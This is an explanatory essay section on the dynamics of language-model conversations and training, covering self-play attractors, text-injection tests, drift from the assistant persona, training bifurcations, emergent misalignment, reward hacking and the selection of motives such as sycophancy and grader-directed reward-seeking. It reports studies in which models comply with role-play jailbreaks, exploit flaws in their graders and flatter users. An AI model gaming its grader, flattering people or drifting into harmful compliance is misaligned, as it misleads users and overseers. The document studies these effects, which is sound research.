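In self-play, the models' average paths started close together and moved apart, each toward its own region. To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping compared each model's final replies with those of the model nearest to it:

S = (average squared distance between the two models' endpoints) / (average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their center)

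The scores for the eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. One of the eight, Claude Opus 4.5, debated for only 10 turns. The researchers take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbor's, but the formula can't give a score below 1. Suppose a model's endpoints lie on a line at −1 and 1, so that their average squared distance from the center is 1. If another model has the same endpoints, the squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the score is their average, 2. If all the other model's endpoints lie at 0, the score is 1.

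Four of the eight models scored below 2, the score for two identical sets, so these scores are not evidence of separation. The regions may still differ, because two sets of endpoints can scatter widely in most of the embedding's 384 dimensions but stay consistently apart in one. The models look separate when their replies are plotted along the two directions of greatest variation.

Two further experiments suggest that the regions are not just a product of the set-up. When both debaters had the neutral role of "discussant", the paths still separated by model. When the researchers repeated some of the debates three times, the runs ended in similar places.

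However, a model that ends conversations in a characteristic region may not return there after a disturbance. Researchers could test this stability by replacing a few of the model's replies in the middle of a debate with another model's and then letting the original model continue. For five of the eight models, replies on the various topics were more spread out at the end of the conversation than at the start, so these models were not converging on a single point.

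Mixed play pairs two different models for the whole debate, so it changes the rule of the system rather than perturbing its state. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's endpoint moved toward its partner's self-play endpoint, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, by 0.27 on average, and each of its five partners moved further toward it than it moved toward them, though the difference was slight for Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, by 0.67, but its only partner in the published pairings was GPT-4o mini. Across all 17 pairings, the distance between the two models' endpoints shrank by an average of 24 percent.

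This measure tends to overstate the partner's influence because a self-play debate sometimes happens to end somewhere unusual for a model. The model's next debate will then probably end somewhere more typical, and part of that change will count as movement toward the partner. The models also moved sideways, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints.

The content of the replies is better evidence that models influence each other. Another language model scored every turn for eight traits, such as flattery and agreement. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and other models began to do the same when they talked with it. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

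### Injecting text in measured doses

Kaplanski ran the kind of disturbance test that the debates lack, mostly on GPT-4o mini. In the main experiment, the model continued a text for 30 steps, with each output appended to the text. At a chosen step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens written to look like a natural continuation. Kaplanski computed each state's embedding from its last 4,000 characters, then grouped similar embeddings into clusters to determine whether a run had ended in a different one.

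After about 40 tokens of text, or two sentences, were injected, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. Longer injections raised this share to about 67 percent. But two undisturbed runs with the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, because the model picks its tokens at random. The injected text therefore accounts for at most about 32 percentage points.

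A run can also jump to another cluster and then return. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36 percent of runs jumped after a 400-token injection and were still outside their original cluster at the end. Only about 16 percent were still in the cluster they had jumped to. Some of the runs that stayed away would probably have drifted out anyway.

Much of this recovery occurs because, within 10 to 15 steps, new output pushes the injected text out of the 12,000 characters the model can see. The recovery is therefore limited evidence that the loop is stable. When the loop kept its full history, the injected text stayed in view and could keep influencing the output. Half of those runs left their original cluster for good at about 400 tokens, and 75 to 80 percent did at 1,500.

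The content of the text also mattered. Coherent but off-topic text had little effect in this loop, with 22 to 26 percent of runs switching. In the loop with full history, large doses of one repeated passage permanently dislodged 54 to 58 percent of runs, compared with 74 to 79 percent for equally large doses of varied text. Kaplanski suggests that repetition makes it easier for the model to identify what it has to recover from.

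Nearly every injection changed where loops with a replace rule ended up, because the injected text took the place of the model's output as the next state. These loops therefore seemed far more fragile than they did in a later test, where Kaplanski showed the model the injected text for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. The share of runs that switched then fell to between 12 and 32 percent, which suggests that the earlier result came from the update rule rather than a weakness of the model.

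These numbers come from one small model, with a partial replication on another from the same company, and they depend on how Kaplanski drew the clusters. The method is more widely useful, because if someone reports that a conversation has an attractor, we can ask how much injected text it takes to move the conversation out of it, how often the conversation would have left without that text, and how long the text stays in the model's context.

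### Drift from the assistant persona

The loops so far have states made of text, but in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a quantity inside the model. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The assistant axis is the direction they got by taking the activations of the model's ordinary assistant persona and subtracting the average over all the roles. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

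Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being studied stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. Models that had moved further from the assistant end in one turn were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

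In a long conversation, the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues found that this message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. If the model drifted, as people often describe it, each message would move it some distance from where it was, so the message should predict the *change* in position.

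The conversation can still drift, because the user's next message depends on the model's reply. For example, an emotional reply may lead the user to write a more emotional message. Researchers could separate this feedback from any inertia inside the model by sending the same message after different conversation histories. Position on the assistant axis does not depend mainly on its previous value, as the relative phase of two fingers does.

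The axis is still useful for control. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along it, and whenever the activations fell below that minimum, they added just enough of the assistant direction to bring them back. With a minimum of 5, for example, they would add 2 to a position of 3 and leave a position of 7 unchanged. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use role-play to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The correction works like a thermostat, but the researchers added it to the models. By their account, training had tied the models only loosely to the assistant persona.

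### Whether any of these attractors is a goal

Of these patterns, spiritual bliss looks most like a goal. Conversations reached it from many starting points, including unrelated tasks. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kyle Fish of Anthropic about the research, reports that it appeared even in conversations that began adversarially. When Anthropic's researchers showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the interactions as joyous, if it had experiences at all, and concluded that they should continue. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online essay, considers the possibility that Claude normally satisfies its preferences by helping users and finds another way to satisfy them when no user is present.

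But a reply in the discussion of that essay points out that calling a state joyous is different from steering toward it. Claude might also call many other conversations joyous. In Anthropic's tests of the model's task preferences, designing a low-cost water filter for poor or disaster-struck areas was among the highest-rated tasks, and two instances with complete freedom could have worked on that.

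The habit explanation needs only a small bias. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) compares the conversations to an AI that repeatedly redraws its own picture until a bias almost invisible in one picture becomes a caricature. If each reply were 10 percent more spiritual than the one before, few readers would notice the change from one reply to the next, but 30 turns would multiply the original amount by about 17. Ordinary conversation would then be an unstable fixed point, like x = 0 in dx/dt = rx − x³ when r is positive. The essay on spiritual bliss calls this type of explanation the most plausible and suggests that simplicity, self-reference, certainty or agreement might be building up.

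Both explanations are consistent with conversations settling in the same place from many starting points, and with a newly trained model settling somewhere else. Their predictions differ when something blocks the usual path to bliss, such as a partner that keeps changing the subject or a filter that removes all spiritual vocabulary. A model with bliss as its goal should look for another route, while a model with a habit should end up wherever its slightly biased replies lead under the new conditions.

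One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to such a test. When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared. An agent trying to reach that state would have had a reason to stay. The goal explanation could still be right if the instances didn't know what was coming, or if they valued a graceful ending more, but either assumption would need its own evidence.

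In many of the debates, too, style was more durable than the closest thing each model had to a goal, the side it was instructed to defend. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral positions whichever side they were on, and GPT sometimes came to support what it was supposed to oppose. Grok, however, stayed strongly supportive throughout. Claude Haiku's remarks about the conversation spread to its partners, although nobody had asked for them.

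When instances of Claude Mythos Preview talk to each other, the attractor even conflicts with what they appear to be trying to do. Anthropic reports that they sometimes invent a small project to work on together and drop it within a few turns. They then say goodbye, promise not to reply again, and reply anyway. If we inferred their goal from where these conversations settle, we would conclude that they wanted to keep saying goodbye.

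## Abrupt changes during training and whether they are bifurcations

Anthropic compared finished models and noticed that the blissful ending had disappeared. Researchers can watch such changes happen in a single network by saving copies of it (checkpoints) throughout training. Sometimes a network's behavior hardly changes for a long time and then changes within a few training steps. Such a sudden change is a bifurcation only if the attractors themselves change.

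The two-finger model suggests two ways to check whether an abrupt change is a bifurcation. One is to look for critical slowing, where the system recovers more slowly from a nudge just before the switch. The other is to look for hysteresis, where the pattern at a given speed depends on what came before.

### A plateau and a jump without a bifurcation

The smallest two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another. Its overall strength, a, is the product of the two weights, and training should bring it to some value s. If the loss is (s − a)²/2, gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate of (s − a) times the other weight. When the two weights are equal, this gives

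τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the equations for larger linear networks. Under certain conditions, such a network learns each feature of its data separately, as if each feature had its own copy of this equation.

Suppose s and τ are both 1 and a starts at one millionth. It takes 5.8 units of time for a to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. During those 2.2 units, the loss falls from 81 percent of its starting value to 1 percent. If a starts at one trillionth instead, it takes 12.7 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2.

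The equation always has an unstable fixed point at 0 and a stable one at s, so the attractors don't change during training. When both weights are 0, the network is at a saddle. If we displace the two weights by equal and opposite amounts, they return to 0, but if we displace them by the same amount, they move further away. A network with small initial weights starts near this saddle, and the plateau is the time it takes to leave.

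A network with several features can go through several plateaus. If a second feature has s = 0.5 and also starts at one millionth, it is half learned after about 13.1 units of time, compared with 6.9 for the first. The loss therefore falls in two steps, even though the training rule and the data stay the same.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added the randomness of training on small batches of data. Their networks learned the features in the same order, but usually more slowly. According to their formula, if the labels contain no errors, the random variation in a feature's strength peaks when a two-layer network has learned half of the feature and disappears when the feature is fully learned. The movements of Kelso's subjects also became more variable before they switched, so someone who relied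 on rising variation alone could mistake an escape from a saddle for a bifurcation.

We can tell the two cases apart by perturbing the system slightly. If we raise a from 0.0001 to 0.001 during the plateau, it doesn't return to its earlier value, and the jump comes about 1.15 units of time sooner. A system at an attractor that is about to lose its stability does return after a small perturbation, but it takes longer to do so as the loss of stability gets closer.

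Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have seen several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type, but that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on their similarity to linear ones. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one has yet proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training. Saddles are therefore a plausible explanation for a jump in a large model, but researchers have to test it in each case.

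### A penalty that creates a second attractor

*RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple learner that can go through a real bifurcation. The learner makes a series of two-way choices and earns a reward only if all are correct. With no penalty for failure, its expected reward stays near zero and then jumps, and the jump comes later when there are more choices. This jump is another escape from a saddle.

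The control parameter is the size of the penalty for failing. This example uses 13 choices, a reward of 1 and a learner whose weights have a fixed overall length. By Patel and colleagues' equations, a learner that starts at random ends up getting about 91 percent of its choices right with a penalty of 0.2, but about 52 percent, barely better than guessing, with a penalty of 0.3. A second attractor appears when the penalty is about a quarter of the reward. At 0.3, the better outcome is still stable, but a learner has to start above roughly 61 percent to reach it.

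Patel and colleagues also measured critical slowing, with the learner taking longer to settle as the penalty approached the critical value from below. The equations imply hysteresis too, since a learner that has reached 91 percent with a penalty of 0.2 should stay near that level if the penalty then rises to 0.3.

The penalty is constant within each run, so the bifurcation appears as a difference between runs. A jump within a single run under a fixed training recipe is a different kind of event. Researchers usually have to vary the recipe to find a bifurcation.

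### When a Bayesian learner changes its preferred solution

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers another explanation for sudden changes. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities after each example. For each group of similar settings, which we can call a solution, the theory gives a free energy of roughly

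F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ is its complexity. The learner favors the solution with the lowest F.

The complexity λ reflects how precisely the weights have to be set. If the loss rises from its minimum like x², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum cover a width proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2. If it rises like x⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. With n examples, the weights that fit well are roughly those whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, and they make up about n^(−λ) of all the weights. The term λ log n is the negative logarithm of that share.

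Suppose that an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a complexity 5 higher. The accurate solution gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 5 log n from its complexity. The two amounts are equal when n/log n = 500, or near n = 4,170. At 4,000 examples, the learner favors the simple solution by about 4 to 1, and at 4,400 it favors the accurate one by almost 8 to 1.

This changes which solution is preferred, unlike the escape from a saddle. It still isn't a bifurcation of gradient descent, because both solutions can remain minima of the loss throughout.

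Gradient descent may not switch at the same point as a Bayesian learner, or at all. A Bayesian learner compares all the settings at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and responds only to the local slope. It can stay in a simple solution long after a better one becomes more probable. Random variation between batches doesn't make up for this. Corlouer and colleagues explain that training would approximate Bayesian learning if this noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and if the loss had no flat directions at its minima. Neither condition holds in neural networks, and training can get stuck along flat directions where a Bayesian learner would not.

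In the linear network, the length of the plateau depends on the initial weights and the strength of the feature. The plateau would be the same with unlimited data, so n may not be the variable that matters.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proposed that each sudden change in training nevertheless has a Bayesian counterpart, and found evidence for some of these pairs in a very small network. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimated λ throughout transformer training in two settings, along with the loss and the models' behavior. It found a connection between λ and the stages of learning but called the evidence preliminary.

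### An agent that moves from the corner to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on a version of the cheese maze without inner walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and on a random square in the rest. The researchers varied the share of random episodes and the discount rate, which is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. At a discount rate of 0.98, arriving ten steps later reduces that value by 18 percent.

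With 60 percent random episodes and this discount rate, the agents typically went through three phases. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. The phases were long and the transitions fairly quick. During the transitions, regret (the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward) fell sharply while the estimated λ rose. Across 25 agents, λ averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases.

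The theory predicted this pattern, but escaping a saddle can also produce it, because a linear network too becomes more complex with each feature it learns. The agents left the corner-seeking phase though the training recipe had not changed, so the phase was at most a place where their training stayed for a while.

The training recipe affected which phases occurred. When the discount rate was 0.99 and at least 60 percent of the episodes were random, the agents skipped the corner-seeking phase. Earlier work had found that when the cheese was always in the corner, agents learned to seek the corner and never stopped. Elliott and colleagues didn't report a test for hysteresis, but one would be easy to run. We could continue training an agent that already seeks the cheese, but with the cheese always in the corner. It would still earn the full reward, so it would probably keep seeking the cheese.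 If so, two agents with the same final recipe would have different apparent goals because of their training histories.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it in a simpler form and reported a sharp transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Emergent Mirage* that Turner's group froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Turner's group looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's path by measuring the cosine similarity between two vectors, one from the adapter's current position to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. The similarity is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight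 line and +1 if it reverses course.

Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment but found that the turn didn't predict it. A spike in the similarity around step 200 didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and in later phases the measure went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse.

Part of the apparent suddenness can come from the scoring. Rao and colleagues, like Turner's group, counted a coherent answer as misaligned if another model gave it fewer than 30 points out of 100 for alignment. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls steadily from 90 to 20. When the average reaches 50, only 2 percent of the answers count as misaligned, but when it reaches 20, 84 percent do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence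 that measured misalignment changes substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used average scores instead. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. By then the model had already learned 93 percent of the coding task.

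The timing varied a lot. The last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference came at step 24 in one run of Qwen3-235B and at step 12 in the other. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, this checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. By then, the models had learned 93 percent of the task on average.

A delay like this doesn't require a bifurcation. In the linear network with two features, the slower feature is still below 1 percent of its final strength when the faster one has reached 93 percent. Broad misalignment could be a slower feature too, though nobody has shown that it is.

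A bifurcation with two stable outcomes would be more plausible if researchers found models that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed aligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to produce such models by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong examples among runs with a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence against a second stable outcome, but a different method might still find one.

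### Tests for hysteresis

Rao and colleagues trained their model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of bad advice, which looked like strong hysteresis. After the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

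Other studies have found that a model's earlier training affects how it responds to later training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put a Llama model through five rounds of misalignment and realignment and found that the two processes didn't reverse each other, even with the same dataset. In each new round, the model was less unsafe after misalignment and more unsafe after realignment than in the previous one, until its behavior settled. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that earlier fine-tuning makes later realignment faster.

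These effects need not be hysteresis in the strict sense, which requires at least two attractors under the same conditions. The state of a system with a single attractor also depends on its history if we stop the system before it settles. For example, if dx/dt = −x, a state that starts at 1 is still at 0.37 after one unit of time, while a state that starts at 0 stays at 0.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the most explicit test with a control parameter. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models on pairs of better and worse answers, varying a setting, β, that balances these preferences against staying close to the original model. Only Mistral-7B changed sharply. Its score on logic questions was positive in a narrow band around β = 0.01 and negative elsewhere. However, most scores near the band were within 0.16 of zero, and at a nearby setting the standard deviation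 between repeated runs was about 0.13.

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained some copies of Mistral-7B for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and others for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The average logic score was 0.29 for the direct route and −0.12 for the indirect one. But the test used only three logic questions and five runs per route, and the indirect route involved twice as much training. Training copies for 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether the higher β or the extra training caused the difference.

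| Study | Control parameter | Measured signature | Hysteresis or critical slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Penalty for failure | Two stable outcomes above a critical penalty | Critical slowing found; hysteresis implied by the equations |
| *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* | None; followed training over time | Loss and estimated λ change in stages | No test |
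| Elliott and colleagues | Share of random episodes; discount rate | Regret falls as estimated λ rises | No test |
| Turner and colleagues, retested by Rao and colleagues | Good or bad advice (in the retest) | Turn in the adapter's path; share of misaligned answers | Apparent hysteresis mostly due to answer length |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Secure or insecure code; learning rate | Late gap in average alignment scores | No test |
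| Pollanen | β | Logic score changes sign in a narrow band | Possible hysteresis, not separated from extra training |

### Predicting when the switch comes

Utility descriptions are useful both before and after a switch. In the last two phases of training, "it wants the corner" and then "it wants the cheese" correctly predict where Elliott and colleagues' agent will go when the cheese is moved. But neither description explains why the switch comes after a particular amount of training. "It maximizes reward" doesn't explain this either, because the reward function is the same before and after. We could describe the agent as having both desires, with weights that change during training, but we would then need an equation for how the weights change, which is a dynamical description.

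The free energy is something of an exception, because it treats learning as minimizing a quantity and also gives a time for the switch. However, that quantity describes the learning process rather than the agent. Predicting the switch in advance requires the loss and complexity of a solution that the network hasn't reached yet. The predicted time is also sensitive to errors. If the complexity difference in the earlier example were 6 instead of 5, the switch would come near 5,125 training examples instead of 4,170.

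Dynamical descriptions don't predict the timing automatically either, as the failure of the adapter's turn to predict misalignment shows. They have done better with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulator to predict the step at which at least half of a model's attempts at coding problems would be hacks. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and it learns from real runs how each batch of attempts changes them. (Reward makes successful strategies more common.)

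The point at which hacking took over depended on how often the model hacked before training, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts. The simulator, trained on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes with an error of 11.3 percent. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each recipe gave a larger error, 23.5 percent, because the onset varies so much from run to run. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to find an order of problems that delayed hacking by 96.6 percent.

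The weights may change quite smoothly during this kind of training. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the main component of the weight changes grew almost linearly as models learned to reason. They could extrapolate it from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 percent. Smooth changes in the weights can still produce an abrupt change in behavior. If a model always chooses its highest-scoring answer, and another answer's score slowly rises, the choice switches as soon as that score becomes the highest.

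Both methods need some information about the coming change. Cai and colleagues extend a trend that has already begun, and Deng and colleagues' simulator has a category for hacking because the researchers already knew which flaws the model could exploit. Neither method would have predicted Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model on insecure code made it give harmful answers on other topics.

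## How reinforcement learning selects motives

Deng and colleagues' simulator models reinforcement learning as a competition in which strategies that earn more reward become more common. Motives can compete in the same way. Suppose a model approaches some coding problems by thinking about what the user wants, and others by thinking about what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. If thinking about the grader earns higher scores on average, training will make it more common, even if nobody meant to encourage it.

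*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, uses "motive" for any description of a model's inputs and outputs that helps us predict its decisions. A motive need not be a human-like desire, and can be as small as a preference for closing every open bracket. Such a motive is a small-scale utility description. But the share of attempts that a motive drives changes during training, so that share is also the state of a dynamical system.

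### Two motives in competition

Biologists describe this kind of competition with the replicator equation. Let A and B be the amounts of two strategies in a very large population, each growing in proportion to its average reward:

dA/dt = r_A × A and dB/dt = r_B × B

If p is A's share of the total, its odds are p/(1 − p) = A/B. The logarithm of these odds rises at the constant rate r_A − r_B, the difference in reward, which we can call Δ. A small change in p changes the log odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so

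dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

With Δ = 0.1, a motive that starts out behind 1 percent of attempts takes about 46 units of time to reach 50 percent. Its share stays below 10 percent for about the first 24 units, so someone watching the training run would see a plateau followed by a rapid rise. This is another slow escape from an unstable fixed point, here p = 0. A motive that starts at 0.1 percent takes about 69 units, and each further tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 23 more.

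If Δ is negative, the share falls toward 0 instead. The two fixed points, p = 0 and p = 1, therefore exchange stability when Δ passes through zero. This exchange is a bifurcation, and Δ is its control parameter. A slight change to a grader could change which motive eventually dominates, but the effect might take a long time to show. At Δ = 0.01, the share takes 460 units to climb from 1 percent to 50 percent.

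A learning rule follows the replicator equation if each small update multiplies a strategy's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, does this when each strategy has its own adjustable score. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that Bayes's rule has the same algebra, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of the reward factor. The paper also says that some softmax policy-gradient methods take replicator form, but that this doesn't make every reinforcement-learning method an example of the equation.

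Plain softmax policy gradient, for instance, behaves differently. It gives each strategy a score ℓ and a probability proportional to e^ℓ, and moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. A rare strategy hardly affects the average reward, so its score hardly moves. With two strategies, the log odds rise at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ instead of Δ, which gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

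Under plain policy gradient with Δ = 0.1, the climb to half takes about 540 units from 1 percent and about 5,060 from 0.1 percent. The units depend on the learning rate, so we should compare the ratios. Starting ten times rarer makes the climb one and a half times as long under the replicator equation, but more than nine times as long under plain policy gradient. Language models share their weights across strategies and prompts, so neither equation describes them exactly.

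### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a more general equation in 1970. It describes how the average level of any trait changes from one generation to the next, or from one training step to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is a score for how much of the trait an answer shows, and T is the average of s over the answers the model gives. The weight ω is an answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with high s tend to have high ω. Both terms average over the model's answers before the step. We derive the equation by subtracting the old average, E[s], from the new one, E[ω(s + Δs)]. Because ω averages 1, E[ωs] − E[s] is the covariance.

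The covariance is the selection term, which measures how far training has shifted probability toward answers that show the trait. The other term, transmission, measures how much the same answer's trait score changes. Transmission is zero for flattery, because an answer that flatters the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because the network may come to represent the same idea with different activations.

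Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly, and half of its correct answers but only a quarter of its wrong ones flatter the user. Flattery then appears in 35 percent of answers. A training step that raises correct answers to 60 percent, without changing anything else, gives correct answers a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones a weight of 2/3. Flattery rises to 40 percent, although the grader did not score it. This increase equals the covariance between an answer's weight and whether it flatters, which is 0.05.

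We can recover the replicator equation by adding an assumption about ω. Let s be 1 for attempts driven by a given motive and 0 for the rest, and suppose a short training step of length dt gives each attempt a weight of ω = 1 + (reward − average reward)dt. The covariance is then p(1 − p)Δ dt.

The Price equation can't forecast anything without an assumption of this kind. It holds for every training step because it follows from the definitions, so *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* treats it as accounting rather than as a law about how ω will behave.

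### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares these changes to hitchhiking in language models, in which training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward function doesn't target.

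The first experiment used a simulated learner that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality, which alone determined how often it earned a reward, and some actions carried a label that did not affect the reward. The label spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in runs without hints, each question included a hint about the answer, supposedly from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave each trained model 512 new questions with wrong hints and tested how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested a different wrong one. Models whose training hints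 had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, the difference stayed near zero.

"Hitchhiking" is a slightly misleading name for this result, because the sycophancy was itself a successful strategy in training, whereas floppy ears do nothing to make a fox tame. With four options, a guess is right 25 percent of the time, so a model that can't do the arithmetic doubles its score by following a hint that is right half the time.

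Another experiment resembles the fox example more closely. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of separate features, on a model learning to solve word problems. They selected 15 features by how strongly each correlated with reward before training. They also froze the layers that produce these features, so transmission was zero. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, but most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 training steps, even though the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

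In both language-model experiments, the Price equation accounted closely for the changes. For the features, the estimated and measured changes at each step correlated at 0.98. But computing ω requires the model from after the step, so this agreement confirms that the accounting works with limited samples but does not predict the next step. The correlation before training was more useful for forecasting because it usually predicted the direction of the change, though not its size or when it would stop. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting a whole run would require further assumptions about how ω and the traits evolve.

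### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures, which the researchers verified on a range of models and training pipelines. They want to replace the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject with quantities that anyone can measure. One such argument is that varied training favors reward-seeking, which means acting on what one believes the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. According to this argument, thinking about the grader can increase reward in every environment, whereas many other habits help in only one.

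*Physics of RL*, an earlier online essay, turns this argument into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the average reward is

R = p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

Each skill is the average reward that attempts of that kind earn. Local skill consists of habits that work in one environment and may be useless in another. All three quantities change at different speeds during training, and progress in one environment can carry over to others.

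Training can favor reward-seeking because it starts out more effective or because its skill improves faster. For example, explicit reasoning about the grader might help a model discover what earns reward. But skill under local motives improves too, and if it catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, both earn the same reward and training stops favoring reward-seeking.

We can add this race to the replicator equation. Suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.1, and practice in an environment shrinks the advantage there to 37 percent of its size every 30 units of time. A training run of 100 units is divided equally between N environments. Local skill doesn't carry over between them, but the tendency to seek reward carries over completely. By the end of the run, the log odds of reward-seeking have risen by

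0.1 × 30N × (1 − e^(−100/(30N)))

| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking, starting at 1% | Final share, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2% |
| 3 | 81% | 30% |
| 10 | 98% | 83% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. With ten environments, each local skill gets a tenth of the practice, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage longer. Every environment also strengthens the general habit of reward-seeking. Its share passes one half with two environments if it starts at 1 percent, but needs five if it starts at 0.1 percent. *Physics of RL* finds the same relation between starting share and variety, but in a model that trains until nothing changes. The relation also held in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting conditions and in how much they had in common.

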